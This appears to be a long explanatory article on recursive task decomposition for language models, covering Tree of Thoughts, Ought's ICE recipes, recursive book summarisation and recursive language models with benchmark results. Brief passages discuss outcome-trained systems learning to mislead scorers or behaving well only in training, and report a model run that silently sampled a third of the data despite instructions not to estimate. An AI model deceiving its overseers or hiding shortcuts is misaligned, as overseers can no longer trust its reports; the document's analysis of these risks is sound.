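The same team's satisfiability solver also keeps the interface, even though its subquestions are the branches of a search. A satisfiability problem asks whether any choice of true and false values meets a list of conditions. In one example, five scientists decide whether to join a project, under conditions such as "Either Alice joins or Carol joins". The root run supposes that Alice joins and calls a copy of itself on that case. The copy returns "No", because every way of continuing breaks a condition. The root then calls a copy on the case where Alice doesn't join. That case also fails, because one condition now requires Carol to join and another forbids it, so the answer to the whole puzzle is "No".

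The root needs only one "Yes" to settle the puzzle, but both cases must fail before it can answer "No". The team's Go positions work the same way. A player wins if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and loses only if every move leaves the opponent in a winning one.

"Alice joins" isn't a complete question, so the scaffold also includes the original puzzle in every run. If the puzzle counts as part of the question, then the question in each call is whether the conditions can hold in a particular case, and the answer doesn't depend on where the call is in the tree.

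### When papers mix up the two

The word "decompose" causes part of the confusion. Yao and colleagues use it for dividing a line of reasoning into steps, such as one equation at a time. In the instructions for the satisfiability solver, "decompose the problem" means choosing a case to try. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Tree of Thoughts as a method in which a problem "is decomposed into a search over a tree", and illustrates it with making 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. Rahman and Mishra write that the method represents problems as "trees of subproblems". Making 24 from 4, 4 and 10 is in a sense a smaller problem, but the program never needs the answers to two of these problems at once.

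The jump from 4 to 74 percent shows that GPT-4 did better when it could compare several next steps before committing to one. Taken literally, these descriptions might suggest that the jump is also evidence that factored cognition works, but every line of reasoning in that experiment tried to solve the whole puzzle, and no run had to combine answers from other runs.

The opposite mistake is also possible. *Tree of Problems* (Zebaze, Sagot and Bawden, 2024) calls its method "a simpler version of ToT", meaning Tree of Thoughts, but says that the method neither searches nor scores. It splits a problem into smaller problems of the same type, solves those and merges the answers. With GPT-3.5, it sorted lists of 32 numbers correctly 68 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for Tree of Thoughts. Sorting suits decomposition because a model can sort each half and merge them, and comparing rival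 attempts helps little. The result doesn't show that the method would do better on a puzzle like Game of 24, where the hard part is finding the right split. The paper limits the method to problems that divide into similar subproblems.

In *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts*, Pandey, Ghukasyan and colleagues (2025) tested a decomposing program on Game of 24. The program starts a nested copy of itself on any step it classifies as complex. Using GPT-4o-mini, it solved 50 percent of the 20 hardest puzzles. They compared this with 41 percent for Tree of Thoughts, a figure from another paper that used GPT-4 and a random sample of puzzles, and credited recursion for the difference. The harder puzzles and smaller model make their score more impressive, but because both changed, the comparison can't show that recursion was the reason. *MDToC* later reported 56 percent for Tree of Thoughts with GPT-4o-mini,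 though perhaps on easier puzzles. A fair test would use the same model and puzzles for both methods, and would check whether the nested calls divided the puzzle or only tried more combinations.

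## Programs whose steps a developer wrote

In the simplest programs that split a question into parts, a developer decides how to split it and writes the steps as ordinary code, and a language model carries out each step. Researchers were building multi-step language pipelines long before large models existed. In 2021 a team at OpenAI used this approach to summarise whole novels, with people judging the model's work on individual subtasks. In 2022 Ought, the non-profit behind factored cognition, released a toolkit for writing such pipelines with modern models.

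### A recipe that asks itself questions

*Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022) is a tutorial on writing "recipes" with the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), Ought's Python library for running and inspecting them. A recipe is a program that describes how to break down a task. One chapter builds a small version of a thought experiment from Ought's *Factored Cognition* page, in which a person with 15 minutes can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of himself, who may have assistants of their own.

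In outline, the recipe is:

```
answer(question, depth):
    notes = []
    if depth > 0:
        subquestions = model("Split this into 2-5 standalone questions", question)
        for q in subquestions:
            notes.add(q, answer(q, depth - 1))
    return model("Answer, using the notes where helpful", question, notes)
```

At depth 0 the model answers directly. At greater depths it first writes subquestions, which separate runs answer. A final run then answers the original question, with the subquestions and their answers listed above it as background. The real code runs the subquestions in parallel to save time. If the model always writes five subquestions, a depth-2 tree has 31 nodes and takes 37 model calls, because each of the six nodes above the bottom needs one call to split its question and another to answer it.

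The recipe has most of HCH's structure. The same model works at every node, each node sees only its own question and subanswers, and the model writes the subquestions itself. But the developer decides when to split a question. The recipe splits every question above the bottom level, even "What is cognition?", whereas a sensible Hugh would answer that one directly. One exercise in the Primer is to fix this by letting the model choose between answering and asking subquestions.

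The Primer's example question is about the effect of creatine, a dietary supplement, on cognition. With no subquestions, GPT-3 answered that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. At depth 1 it answered that the evidence is mixed, and at depth 2 that it is inconclusive. The deeper answers are more cautious, but the Primer has no correct answer to compare them with. One of the five subquestions, "How does creatine affect cognition?", rewords the original question, and the depth-1 answer closely follows the reply to it. The change may therefore come more from asking the same question twice than from splitting the question up.

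ICE can also run a recipe with a person in place of the model. In "human" mode the program shows the user each prompt, and in "augmented" mode it also offers the model's answer as a default. One user could therefore act out a small HCH tree alone, but not faithfully, because they would remember what they had written at the other nodes. Stuhlmüller and colleagues note that ICE's agents carry no hidden state between calls "except for humans".

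### Finding the step that failed

ICE saves a trace of each run, which records the function calls with their inputs and outputs. The developer opens it in a browser and sees the calls as a tree that expands level by level. He can sort and filter all the calls to one function in a table, and select any call to see its exact prompt, reply and source code in a side panel. If a program that makes hundreds of calls gives a wrong answer, he can follow the tree down to the call where the mistake began.

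Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, turned this into a working method. The developer:

1. writes a minimal program with one or two steps;
2. runs it on questions with known answers;
3. scores the results;
4. uses the traces to find which step caused each error;
5. splits that step further, or gives it better instructions or more context, and runs the program again.

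They tried the method on tasks from Elicit, Ought's research assistant, which finds academic papers and answers questions about them. Two of the tasks concerned randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign people at random to groups called arms and compare the results. The first was to determine whether a trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. The second was to list a paper's experiments, the arms of each, and how well participants stuck to their treatment. The third task used questions about language-processing papers from a public dataset, QASPER.

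The starting program was the one Elicit already used. A small ranking model picked the paragraph most relevant to the question, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered from that paragraph alone. Accuracy rose on every task, measured on test questions the team had set aside.

| Task | Test items | Starting program | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
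| List the experiments | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| List the arms | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Describe adherence to treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

In the placebo task, for example, the starting program misclassified 14 trials, all of which had a placebo. Each time, the ranking model had missed the paragraph that stated this most clearly. The developers then wrote a decomposition that copied how they read such papers. One branch listed the trial's arms, described each one and checked whether any looked like a placebo. Another checked every paragraph for a placebo and combined the results. The developers later found from the traces that almost all the improvement came from reading every paragraph. Whenever the branch on arms found a likely placebo, it also found that participants might have been able to tell which arm they were in, so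 it returned "unclear".

For adherence, all 51 cases in which the program wrongly reported that a paper didn't mention the subject came from the paragraph-picking step. The developers replaced it with text-davinci-002 itself. For each paragraph, they measured the probability the model gave to the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt", and they kept the paragraphs where it was lowest. This raised accuracy from 53 to 61 percent. Adding examples of good answers by an expert raised it to 70 percent. They then used the same steps on the QASPER questions, with examples from that dataset, and again got their best result.

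These gains are little evidence of how well deep trees would work. The program that did best on QASPER has two stages, choosing paragraphs and then answering from them. Reppert and colleagues write that their decompositions mostly help the model use long texts, and that nearly all of them are fairly simple even when they make hundreds of calls. The model could read only about 4,000 tokens at a time, too few for most papers. When the team filled the prompt with as much of the paper as would fit, accuracy was 69 percent on detecting placebos and 30 percent on describing them. Splitting the task might help less with a model that can read the whole paper.

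### Summarising books with people at the nodes

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used a developer-written tree for a different reason, which was to train a model on a task that is very expensive for people to judge. Someone checking a summary of a novel has to read the novel, which took their paid labelers over 12 hours on average.

The program in "Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" cuts a book into chunks of about 600 tokens, and GPT-3, which could read 2,048 tokens, summarises each one. The program then joins 10 to 13 summaries and has the model summarise those, repeating this until one summary covers the whole book. An average book gives about 200 chunks, and the tree usually has a recursion depth of 3. The same model is used at every node. The code does the splitting, so the model never chooses a subquestion. The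 nodes are not fully isolated, because each one also receives as many of the earlier summaries from its own level as will fit. These are included because a passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone.

People trained the model one node at a time. A labeler read a node's input and wrote a summary for the model to imitate. Once the model was good enough, labelers compared pairs of its summaries instead. Each comparison took about 1.8 minutes, while reading a passage and writing a summary took 6.5 minutes. The team used these comparisons to train a second model to predict which summary a labeler would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward for the first model. The reward for a summary depended only on that summary, not on the rest of the tree.

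This program is unusually close to the definition of HCH. Above the bottom level, labelers worked from the model's summaries, so they were answering a question with a machine's help, as in H(Q, M). The team then trained the model on the labelers' answers and judgments and used newer models to prepare the next inputs. Wu, Christiano and colleagues describe this as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition, in which training starts at the bottom of the tree. The model learned to imitate people and to win their approval, and in this respect the program is closer to HCH than most later self-calling programs, whose developers reward correct final answers or use a model without further training.

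The match is imperfect because many labelers following written guidelines took Hugh's place, and they couldn't ask questions. They also judged each summary only against the text the model had received, so they would approve a summary that faithfully repeated a mistake from a lower one. The team considered letting labelers check the original book, but decided against it because of the model's short context window and the extra engineering.

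The team had two labelers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, after GPT-3's training data ends, write a summary and rate the other summaries on a scale of 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15 percent scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like a list of events. The largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, did clearly better when trained on comparisons than when trained on imitation alone.

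A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 chunks of each book, plus the summary that joins them, did about as well on whole books as a model trained on nodes from the entire tree. This supports the idea of a single answerer that works at every level. But mistakes added up on the way to the root, and whole-book summaries were rated significantly lower than any single node's task. Training higher in the tree was also hard because each round changed the model, and with it the summaries that the upper nodes received. The last version of the largest model, which had more training on the full tree, was worse than the one before. The team could not explain why and did not rule out a bug.

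### Supervising the process or the outcome

Ought saw programs like these as a safer way to build AI. It places machine learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. In a process-based system, people understand how the task is broken down and supervise the reasoning steps directly. In an outcome-based system, developers train the whole system together and supervise only the final result.

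Ought's short-term argument is that many important tasks have no results to learn from, but people can still judge whether each step was reasonable. Nobody can yet score a forecast about the distant future, and the same often holds for policy decisions and theoretical research. The long-term argument is that a system trained on outcomes may learn to mislead the people who score it. Reppert and colleagues add that its work may look systematic while being worse in the ways that are hard to measure. In the extreme case, a system might behave well in training but not after developers deploy it.

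Splitting a task into steps doesn't protect against this if developers train all the steps on the final result. Suppose they reward every node in the family's travel tree whenever the family likes the recommendation. If most families who ask have four people, the copy that prices trains could learn to quote four fares when the question asks about one. The root would recommend the right trip more often, but its notes would no longer mean what they appear to mean. Wu and colleagues avoided this by rewarding each node only for its own summary. They still trained on outcomes within a node, since labelers saw the finished summary and not how the model arrived at it.

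The argument has weak points. A developer who knows what a system was trained to achieve may predict its behaviour better than that of a program with thousands of hand-written lines. In that case, human supervisors might better spend their limited time improving the score. Process supervision can also require more human labelling, as it did in a 2022 comparison on maths word problems by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, which Reppert and colleagues cite. In that comparison, feedback on the steps also made the reasoning more correct.

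Ought's own experiments don't test the central claim, because the developers always had the right answers and used them to decide which steps needed work. For a long-range forecast, they would have had to find the bad step by reading alone.

Reppert and colleagues also doubted that their approach would stay competitive. In early 2023 they thought process supervision was ahead because models were too weak to do complex tasks in a single call. They expected outcome training to "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise" unless tools improved. They hoped that models would in time write the decompositions, find the errors and repair the programs, and that training a fast model to copy a slow program would lower the cost of running it.

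Since then, things have largely gone the way they feared. Reasoning models, which learn partly from rewards for correct answers, now do in one chain of thought some of the work that developers used to write into a scaffold, as the Game of 24 results show. Those results don't show whether such a model would beat Ought's recipes at reading trials, and neither do Ought's figures, which come from a 2022 model with a short context window.

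Development of the toolkit stalled. Ought (2023) announced in September 2023 that it had spun off Elicit as a separate company, sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of Ought's staff to it. An independent board that included Christiano approved the sale. Elicit reported $9 million in seed funding and more than 200,000 users a month. The code for ICE and the Primer was still public on Ought's GitHub page in March 2026, but the latest release on the *ought-ice* page of piwheels, a listing of Python packages, was version 0.5.0 from February 2023. PyPI's *Interactive Composition Explorer* page includes a warning that the software is "pre-1.0" and its interface may change at any time.

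### Where hand-written programs break

A decomposition that fits one task closely is often useless for another. The questions about trial arms make sense only for a certain kind of medical paper, and the book program's splitting method works only because every node does the same job. A closely fitted program may not need a model. Reppert and colleagues' short keyword search for terms such as "placebo" and "open-label" detected placebos with 94 percent accuracy, close to the full decomposition's 98 percent, but described only 10 percent of them correctly. The Primer's recursive recipe accepts any question but may reword it instead of breaking it into parts.

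Subanswers can also be wrong because a node lacks context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that the invitation is to dance. The model saw only a short passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A person given the same passage could easily make the same mistake, so better nodes alone wouldn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues also point to mystery novels, where a detail matters only because of what comes later, and to love or resentment that builds up through hints too small for any chapter summary to include.

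Developers can try to restore missing context. The Primer's prompt calls for subquestions that stand alone, and one of the Primer's exercises passes the parent questions down the tree. Reppert and colleagues had a model add missing background to each paragraph in square brackets. Adding this step raised accuracy from 55 to 65 percent on listing experiments, but lowered it from 78 to 75 percent on arms and from 61 to 54 percent on adherence. Most passages about adherence already made sense alone, and the additions confused the model.

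Writing and refining the steps also takes labour. For the two tasks on medical trials, two hired workers wrote reference answers to each question and an Ought employee combined them, usually with substantial changes. Developers then read through the failures, guessed at a cause, rewrote a step and ran everything again. This effort could be worthwhile for Elicit's preset questions, of which there were about 20, but Elicit also let users type their own. Developers can't write specific steps in advance for those questions, so the program needs a general method or a model that chooses the steps itself.

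## Recursive language models: a prompt kept outside the model

When nobody knows the question in advance, the model has to choose the steps. A recursive language model (RLM) lets it do this by writing code that works on the user's prompt, which stays in a REPL variable. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab published the design in December 2025, and the figures below come from their May 2026 revision.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to handle prompts longer than a context window and to avoid "context rot", in which a model's answers get worse as the prompt grows, even while it still fits. Agents usually cope with long texts by compaction, the repeated summarising described earlier. That works when the early details stop mattering, but some questions depend on almost every line.

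### The loop

From the outside, an RLM behaves like any other language model, because it takes in a text and returns a text. In outline, it works like this:

```
answer(prompt):
    session = new REPL with the prompt stored in a variable
    add to the session a function that calls a model
    history = [length of the prompt, its first characters, how to read the rest]
    repeat:
        code = root_model(history)
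        output = session.run(code)
        add the code and a trimmed copy of the output to history
        if the session has a variable named Final:
            return Final
```

The root model might first write code to print ten lines or search for a word. The scaffold runs the code and shows the model the beginning of the output. Anything the code stored in a variable stays in the session at full length. The code can also pass any piece of text to a model, including inside a loop. When the code sets the variable Final, the scaffold returns its value to the user.

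The trimming keeps the root's context window from filling up. If the window holds K tokens and each turn adds at most c, the root gets about K/c turns. GPT-5's window holds 272,000 tokens, so a GPT-5 root would get 136 turns at 2,000 tokens each. Each turn can launch thousands of sub-calls, so the window limits the number of turns but not how much text the whole program can read.

The version that Zhang and colleagues tested differs from this outline in how it stops. The root ends the run by putting its answer in one special tag, or the name of a variable that holds the answer in another. Models often misuse these tags. In transcripts of Qwen3-Coder, 16 percent of turns misused the answer tag and 13 percent misused the variable tag. Some models submitted their plan as the final answer.

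### What an ordinary agent lacks

Zhang and colleagues wrote out their loop next to a similar-sounding agent, one with a code tool, a search tool and a tool for calling another model, and pointed to three differences.

An ordinary agent starts with the user's prompt in its context window, so it has to compact its context when the window fills. A recursive language model (RLM) gives the model a variable name that stands for the prompt. The model can cut up, search or pass on the text without copying it into its own window. The variable is a pointer in Ought's sense.

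An ordinary agent writes its answer token by token, so the answer can't be longer than its context window. A recursive language model can build the answer in a variable, using code and the replies to its sub-calls, and return it without ever loading it into its context window.

The ordinary agent launches each sub-call as a separate action and has to write out every subquestion. To have 3,000 lines labelled one at a time, it would write 3,000 requests. In an RLM, the calls happen inside the code, so a short loop can launch them all, and a nested loop can launch one for every pair of lines. Zhang and colleagues call this symbolic recursion and suggest that it may matter most.

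### One question from start to finish

The OOLONG benchmark, whose tasks require almost every line of a long text, shows why sub-calls inside a loop are useful. In one task, the prompt contains 3,182 general-knowledge questions, one per line, each with a date and a user number. Each question belongs to one of six categories, such as "location" or "numeric value", depending on the kind of answer it asks for, but the prompt doesn't label the questions by category. The task is to determine whether questions asking for a description or abstract concept are more or less common than questions asking for a number.

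Code could quickly count the labels, but no simple rule can assign them. For example, a question in the same dataset about the current unemployment rate asks for a number without using words like "how many". The natural plan is to split the text into lines, have a model label each one and count the labels in Python.

Qwen3-Coder, working as both root and sub-model, did roughly that:

1. It printed the first few lines and the total number of lines.
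2. It wrote functions that send questions to a sub-call and return their categories, and tested them.
3. It ran a loop that took 30 questions at a time, got their labels and added them to two counters. This step made 382 sub-calls and took 112 seconds.
4. It compared the counters and answered that descriptions were less common than numbers.

The answer was correct, and the run cost $0.38. Zhang and colleagues present it as an example of wastefulness, since Qwen3-Coder could have used far fewer calls. But the loop printed in their paper also stops after about 1,000 questions, so the answer is based on about a third of the lines, although the prompt told the model not to estimate. The sample happened to be enough, but if the two categories had been close in size, the same code could easily have put them in the wrong order. The answer is scored as correct, and the shortcut is visible only in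 the code.

A second Qwen3-Coder run failed at the end. The task came from OOLONG-Pairs, a harder set that Zhang and colleagues made from the same data. The model had to list every pair of users who had each asked at least one question from either of two categories. The prompt had 787 questions. Sub-calls labelled them in batches of 100, and the code found 131 matching users, which makes 8,515 pairs. The code stored the list in a variable, and the list was correct if the labels were. But the scaffold didn't accept the model's attempt to return it. The model repeated the labelling several times, then wrote out an answer itself, which was wrong. The run cost $1.12.

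### Tests and results

Zhang and colleagues chose tasks that differ in how much of the prompt matters:

- **CodeQA** has multiple-choice questions about collections of program code, from 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens long.
- **BrowseComp+** has 150 questions, each with 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens. The answer has to be pieced together from several of the documents.
- **OOLONG** has 50 questions about texts of 131,000 tokens, where the work grows in proportion to the number of lines.
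- **OOLONG-Pairs** has 20 questions about texts of 32,000 tokens, where the work grows with the number of pairs of lines. The score is F1, which is high only if the answer includes most of the correct pairs and few wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues compared the RLM with the same model reading the prompt directly, and with several agents. CodeAct runs code but has the prompt in its context window. In the version shown here, its code can also call a model. OpenCode and Claude Code are coding agents, and the versions in the table could read the prompt from a file. The GPT-5 versions of the RLM used GPT-5-mini for sub-calls. The scores below are percentages, with the average cost per question in brackets where the paper reported one.

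| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp+ | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompt read directly | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| GPT-5, CodeAct with sub-calls | 24.0 ($0.06) | 0.0 | 40.0 ($0.85) | 28.4 ($1.11) |
| GPT-5, compaction agent | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| GPT-5, OpenCode with a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5, RLM at depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
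| GPT-5, RLM at depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Qwen3-Coder, prompt read directly | 20.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 36.0 ($0.06) | 0.1 ($0.05) |
| Qwen3-Coder, RLM at depth 0 | 66.0 ($0.18) | 46.0 ($0.82) | 43.5 ($0.32) | 17.3 ($1.77) |
| Qwen3-Coder, RLM at depth 1 | 56.0 ($0.92) | 44.7 ($0.84) | 48.0 ($0.61) | 23.1 ($1.02) |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Code with a file | 62.0 ($1.25) | 84.0 ($2.03) | 48.0 ($0.98) | 6.5 ($2.99) |

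With GPT-5, the RLM at depth 1 beat the plain model on every task. The largest gain was on BrowseComp+, but the plain model scored zero there only because the documents didn't fit in its context window. On OOLONG-Pairs, where the prompts fit easily, the plain model scored 0.1 and the RLM scored 58.0.

OpenCode did slightly better than the RLM at depth 1 on CodeQA and BrowseComp+, where the relevant facts are in a few places, and nearly as well on OOLONG. It fell far behind only on OOLONG-Pairs, possibly because its model has to write out the final answer, while the RLM can return a variable containing thousands of pairs. That would also explain how an RLM with no sub-calls could score 43.9 on OOLONG-Pairs.

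Costs varied widely between runs. A question on OOLONG cost $0.43 on average at depth 1, with a standard deviation of $0.85. Across the tasks, the median RLM run was cheaper than the median direct call, but a few runs in which the model struggled pushed the average above it. RLM runs could also take a long time, because the scaffold made its sub-calls one after another. Zhang and colleagues expect that running them in parallel would remove most of the delay.

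### What the REPL adds and what the sub-calls add

At depth 0, the RLM keeps its REPL but can't make sub-calls to a model. Comparing a direct prompt with depth 0 therefore shows the effect of the REPL alone, and comparing depth 0 with depth 1 shows the effect of sub-calls.

On OOLONG, the REPL alone lowered GPT-5's score from 44.0 to 36.0. Adding sub-calls raised it to 56.0, so they account for the whole gain over GPT-5 alone. Without them, the root model can read only trimmed printouts and otherwise has to guess the labels from keywords. On OOLONG-Pairs, the REPL alone raised the score from 0.1 to 43.9, about three quarters of the total gain.

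On CodeQA and BrowseComp+, almost all of the improvement came from the REPL rather than from sub-calls. In one BrowseComp+ run, the task was to find who won a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew, and the documents came to 8.3 million tokens. GPT-5 first searched them for the names of Filipino dishes and ingredients that it knew of but the question didn't mention. One hit led to the right article. A sub-call found the winner's name there and two more checked it, for a total cost of about 8 cents. The root model could have printed and read that article itself, without sub-calls.

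Sub-calls sometimes made results worse. With them, Qwen3-Coder's score on CodeQA fell from 66.0 to 56.0, and the average question cost five times as much. Its score on BrowseComp+ fell slightly, from 46.0 to 44.7. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the REPL is necessary for long inputs, while sub-calls help when the answer depends on much of the text.

### Other teams' results

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues repeated three of these tests at Apple with the same models and the same GPT-5-mini sub-calls (*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, 2026). The table shows the change in score, in points, from adding sub-calls to an RLM that already has a REPL.

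| Study and root model | CodeQA | BrowseComp+ | OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 | +4.0 | +3.3 | +20.0 |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, GPT-5 | −5.7 | −3.7 | +2.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder | −10.0 | −1.3 | +4.5 |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder | +6.0 | +0.8 | +6.6 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp+, the two teams disagree about whether sub-calls help either model. CodeQA has only 50 questions, so each is worth two points, and a difference of a few points in a single experiment means little. OOLONG is the only task where sub-calls helped in all four comparisons. Even there, GPT-5's 20-point gain shrank to 2.5 in the Apple test, mostly because GPT-5 without sub-calls scored 50.5, compared with 36.0 in the original. The cause isn't clear, but Alizadeh and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge the answers, so a difference in marking may be part of it.

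They conclude that recursion is not the main reason RLMs do well. Their alternative is to run the RLM eight times on each question and choose one run from those that reached the most common answer, preferring short transcripts in which the model reported high confidence at each step. With GPT-5 and no sub-calls, this method scored 74.1 on CodeQA and 94.6 on BrowseComp+, compared with 59.5 and 86.0 for a single RLM run with sub-calls. On OOLONG, the method scored higher with sub-calls (65.5) than without them (60.7).

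This method searches over whole programs, using the OR branching of Tree of Thoughts, and can be combined with decomposition. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the methods at equal running time, but eight attempts run in parallel would probably cost several times as much as one.

Another replication found that the scaffold can hurt a model that already handles long prompts well. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Daren Wang reported that Kimi K2 scored 86.6 percent on OOLONG when it read the prompt directly and 60.0 percent as an RLM at depth 1. DeepSeek v3.2 improved from 0 to 42.1 percent. On a simple test of finding one fact hidden in a long text, both models scored 100 percent directly but fell to 90 and 85 percent with the scaffold. DeepSeek's average time on that test rose from 3.6 to 89.3 seconds.

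Wang ran each condition once on 20 questions, so the gap for Kimi K2 amounts to about five questions. The OOLONG texts were also at most 65,536 tokens long, half the length that Zhang and colleagues used, and shorter texts favour a model that reads the prompt directly.

Formatting accounts for some of the difference in both directions. DeepSeek scored zero because it wrote long explanations instead of the short form the marking program expected, although it had found the answers. Its jump to 42.1 percent is therefore weak evidence that the scaffold improved its reasoning. Kimi K2 had formatting problems inside the scaffold. In one run, after 20 minutes, it returned a line of Python that would print the answer instead of the answer itself.

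The scaffold did badly in a test of reasoning about rules. Besides the collapse on one task described earlier, *DAR* found that GPT-5.1's accuracy on SARA-Numeric, where the answer is a number, fell from 0.692 with a direct prompt to 0.114 as an RLM. On SARA-Binary, where the model chooses between two answers, GPT-5.1 did about equally well either way, and Qwen3-Coder rose from 0.591 to 0.697. *DAR* capped each run at 10 rounds and 50 sub-calls. Those caps might matter on harder questions, but nobody tested looser ones.

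*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) replaces the plain sub-call with a full agent that has its own files, search and code, and can start further agents. The parent writes a script that launches these agents in parallel. On 199 OOLONG questions with texts of up to 4 million tokens, GPT-5 scored 81.4 percent with this method. An earlier study by Cao and colleagues measured 59.2 percent for GPT-5 reading the text directly, 64.4 percent for an RLM and 71.8 percent for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

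Lumer and Paul credit the gap between their system and Codex to the scaffold, since both used GPT-5. But they took the other scores from Cao and colleagues instead of rerunning those systems, and they didn't measure token costs. They also describe the RLM as unable to run code, which is true of its sub-calls but not of its root. Still, Codex beat the RLM here without sub-calls by extracting the labels with text patterns, so keyword rules can work better on OOLONG than the original depth-0 score suggests.

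*Realize What Matters* (September 2026) used the RLM as a baseline for question answering over large document collections. The models tested included small ones from the Qwen3.5 family. It describes the RLM as building no intermediate representation of the documents, such as organised notes. The scaffold doesn't require one, but a model can still build one, as Qwen3-Coder did when it stored a label for each line.

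Nobody seems to have published RLM results with the strongest models of late 2026. The studies above mostly used GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and open models from about the same time. A newer model might write better code at the root, or, like Kimi K2, it might read the prompt so well that the scaffold only hurts its performance.

### Is it only sub-agents under a new name?

In January 2026, readers on the discussion site Hacker News objected that the RLM was nothing new, because programmers already had agents send a sub-agent to read a file and report back, which kept the file out of the main agent's context window. Others asked how a program with a recursion depth of 1 could be called recursive, when its sub-agents can't start sub-agents of their own.

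Zhang and colleagues say, in a passage quoted by one reader, that "RLMs are not agents, nor are they just summarization". They agree that using several model calls in one system is an old idea, but claim that existing agents split up the task, while an RLM can also split up the text, and the model alone decides how. Another reader replied that competent programmers already used sub-agents for this, with the hierarchy decided while the agent runs.

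The objection about depth is right about the default version but not about the versions at depths 2 and 3. The novelty is mainly technical. Most agents offer sub-agents as a tool outside the REPL, whereas Zhang and colleagues put the call inside it, where a loop can use it, which makes a practical difference for a question that needs 3,000 labels.

The RLM experiments don't isolate the effect of calling a model from code. The CodeAct agent could do this too, but it had the whole prompt in its window, so its lower scores are evidence about where to keep the prompt. A direct test would give an agent the prompt as a variable but let it make sub-calls only through a separate tool. OpenCode with the prompt in a file comes closest, but it also differs from an RLM in having to write out its own answers.

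The distinction has since become less useful for telling products apart. Lumer and Paul point out that Anthropic's "dynamic workflows" let a coding agent write a script that launches sub-agents.

### The design compared with HCH

An RLM's root can work on a question without reading all of it, which Hugh can't do in weak HCH. Hugh reads his whole question, so it can't be longer than one person can take in. The root's question is kept in a variable, and the root opens only the parts it needs, like the person in Ought's example who sorts a million items by looking at a few at a time. At depth 1, only the root can do this, because a sub-call has no session in which to use a pointer.

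The variables also give a node memory outside its context window. This memory is closer to a notebook on Hugh's desk than to the shared memory of strong HCH, because the session belongs to one node and a sub-call sees only the text in its own prompt. The variables can hold very long text exactly, but the root has to print the text to read it, and the scaffold trims the printed output.

Recombination differs more. Hugh reads the answers to his subquestions and uses his judgment to combine them, while an RLM's root often writes code that combines answers it hasn't seen. Code is better for counting 3,000 labels, since a model is likely to make mistakes if it counts them without code. Hugh could also use a calculator, so code doesn't by itself make a program less like HCH. But the code will only check for problems that the root anticipated.

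The family in Lyon could run into this. If the root's code picks the smallest of the three prices, it recommends the train without checking whether that price covers all four people. If the root first prints the three answers with any accompanying explanations, it has the same chance as Hugh to catch the error. The scaffold leaves that choice to the model. In the OOLONG run, Qwen3-Coder counted the labels without displaying them, so a sub-call that misapplied the categories could have affected the total without the root detecting it.

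Every node in HCH does the same job, but in a recursive language model the root and the sub-model have different jobs, even when one model fills both roles. The two are often different models, as with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model only to act as the root, because they considered a sub-call an ordinary request that any reasoning model can handle.

On OOLONG, the only step that needs judgment is deciding what kind of answer each question asks for. Oddly, the GPT-5 version gives this step to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5 plans the work and writes the code. If someone used the same program to ask what a careful person would conclude from a million pages of testimony, GPT-5-mini would decide what each page meant, and GPT-5 might read only a few pages.

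## Subquestions fixed by a developer or chosen by the model

Hugh decides what to ask his copies, and he can change his plan after each answer. Ought's recipes leave most of these decisions to a developer, and a recursive language model makes them in code. In several other systems, the model describes a subtask in a sentence or two, and the scaffold gives that description to another run. These systems differ in what triggers a split, what the new run receives and what it sends back.

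### Splitting only after a failure

Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, built an agent that attempts every task before splitting it:

1. A model acting as the "executor" works on the task one action at a time. It ends by declaring success or failure, or it runs out of steps.
2. After a failure, a model acting as the "planner" breaks the task into a few subtasks, usually three to five, and joins them with AND or OR.
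3. The scaffold repeats the procedure on each subtask until it reaches a depth limit.

In one example, the agent has to put a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar house. The executor fails, so the planner writes three subtasks, the first of which is to find a mug. If the executor fails at that too, the planner splits that subtask into looking on the countertop OR in the cabinet, and the agent tries the cabinet only if it found no mug on the countertop. Each new run receives its subtask and some examples of basic skills, such as how to heat an object, and reports success or failure.

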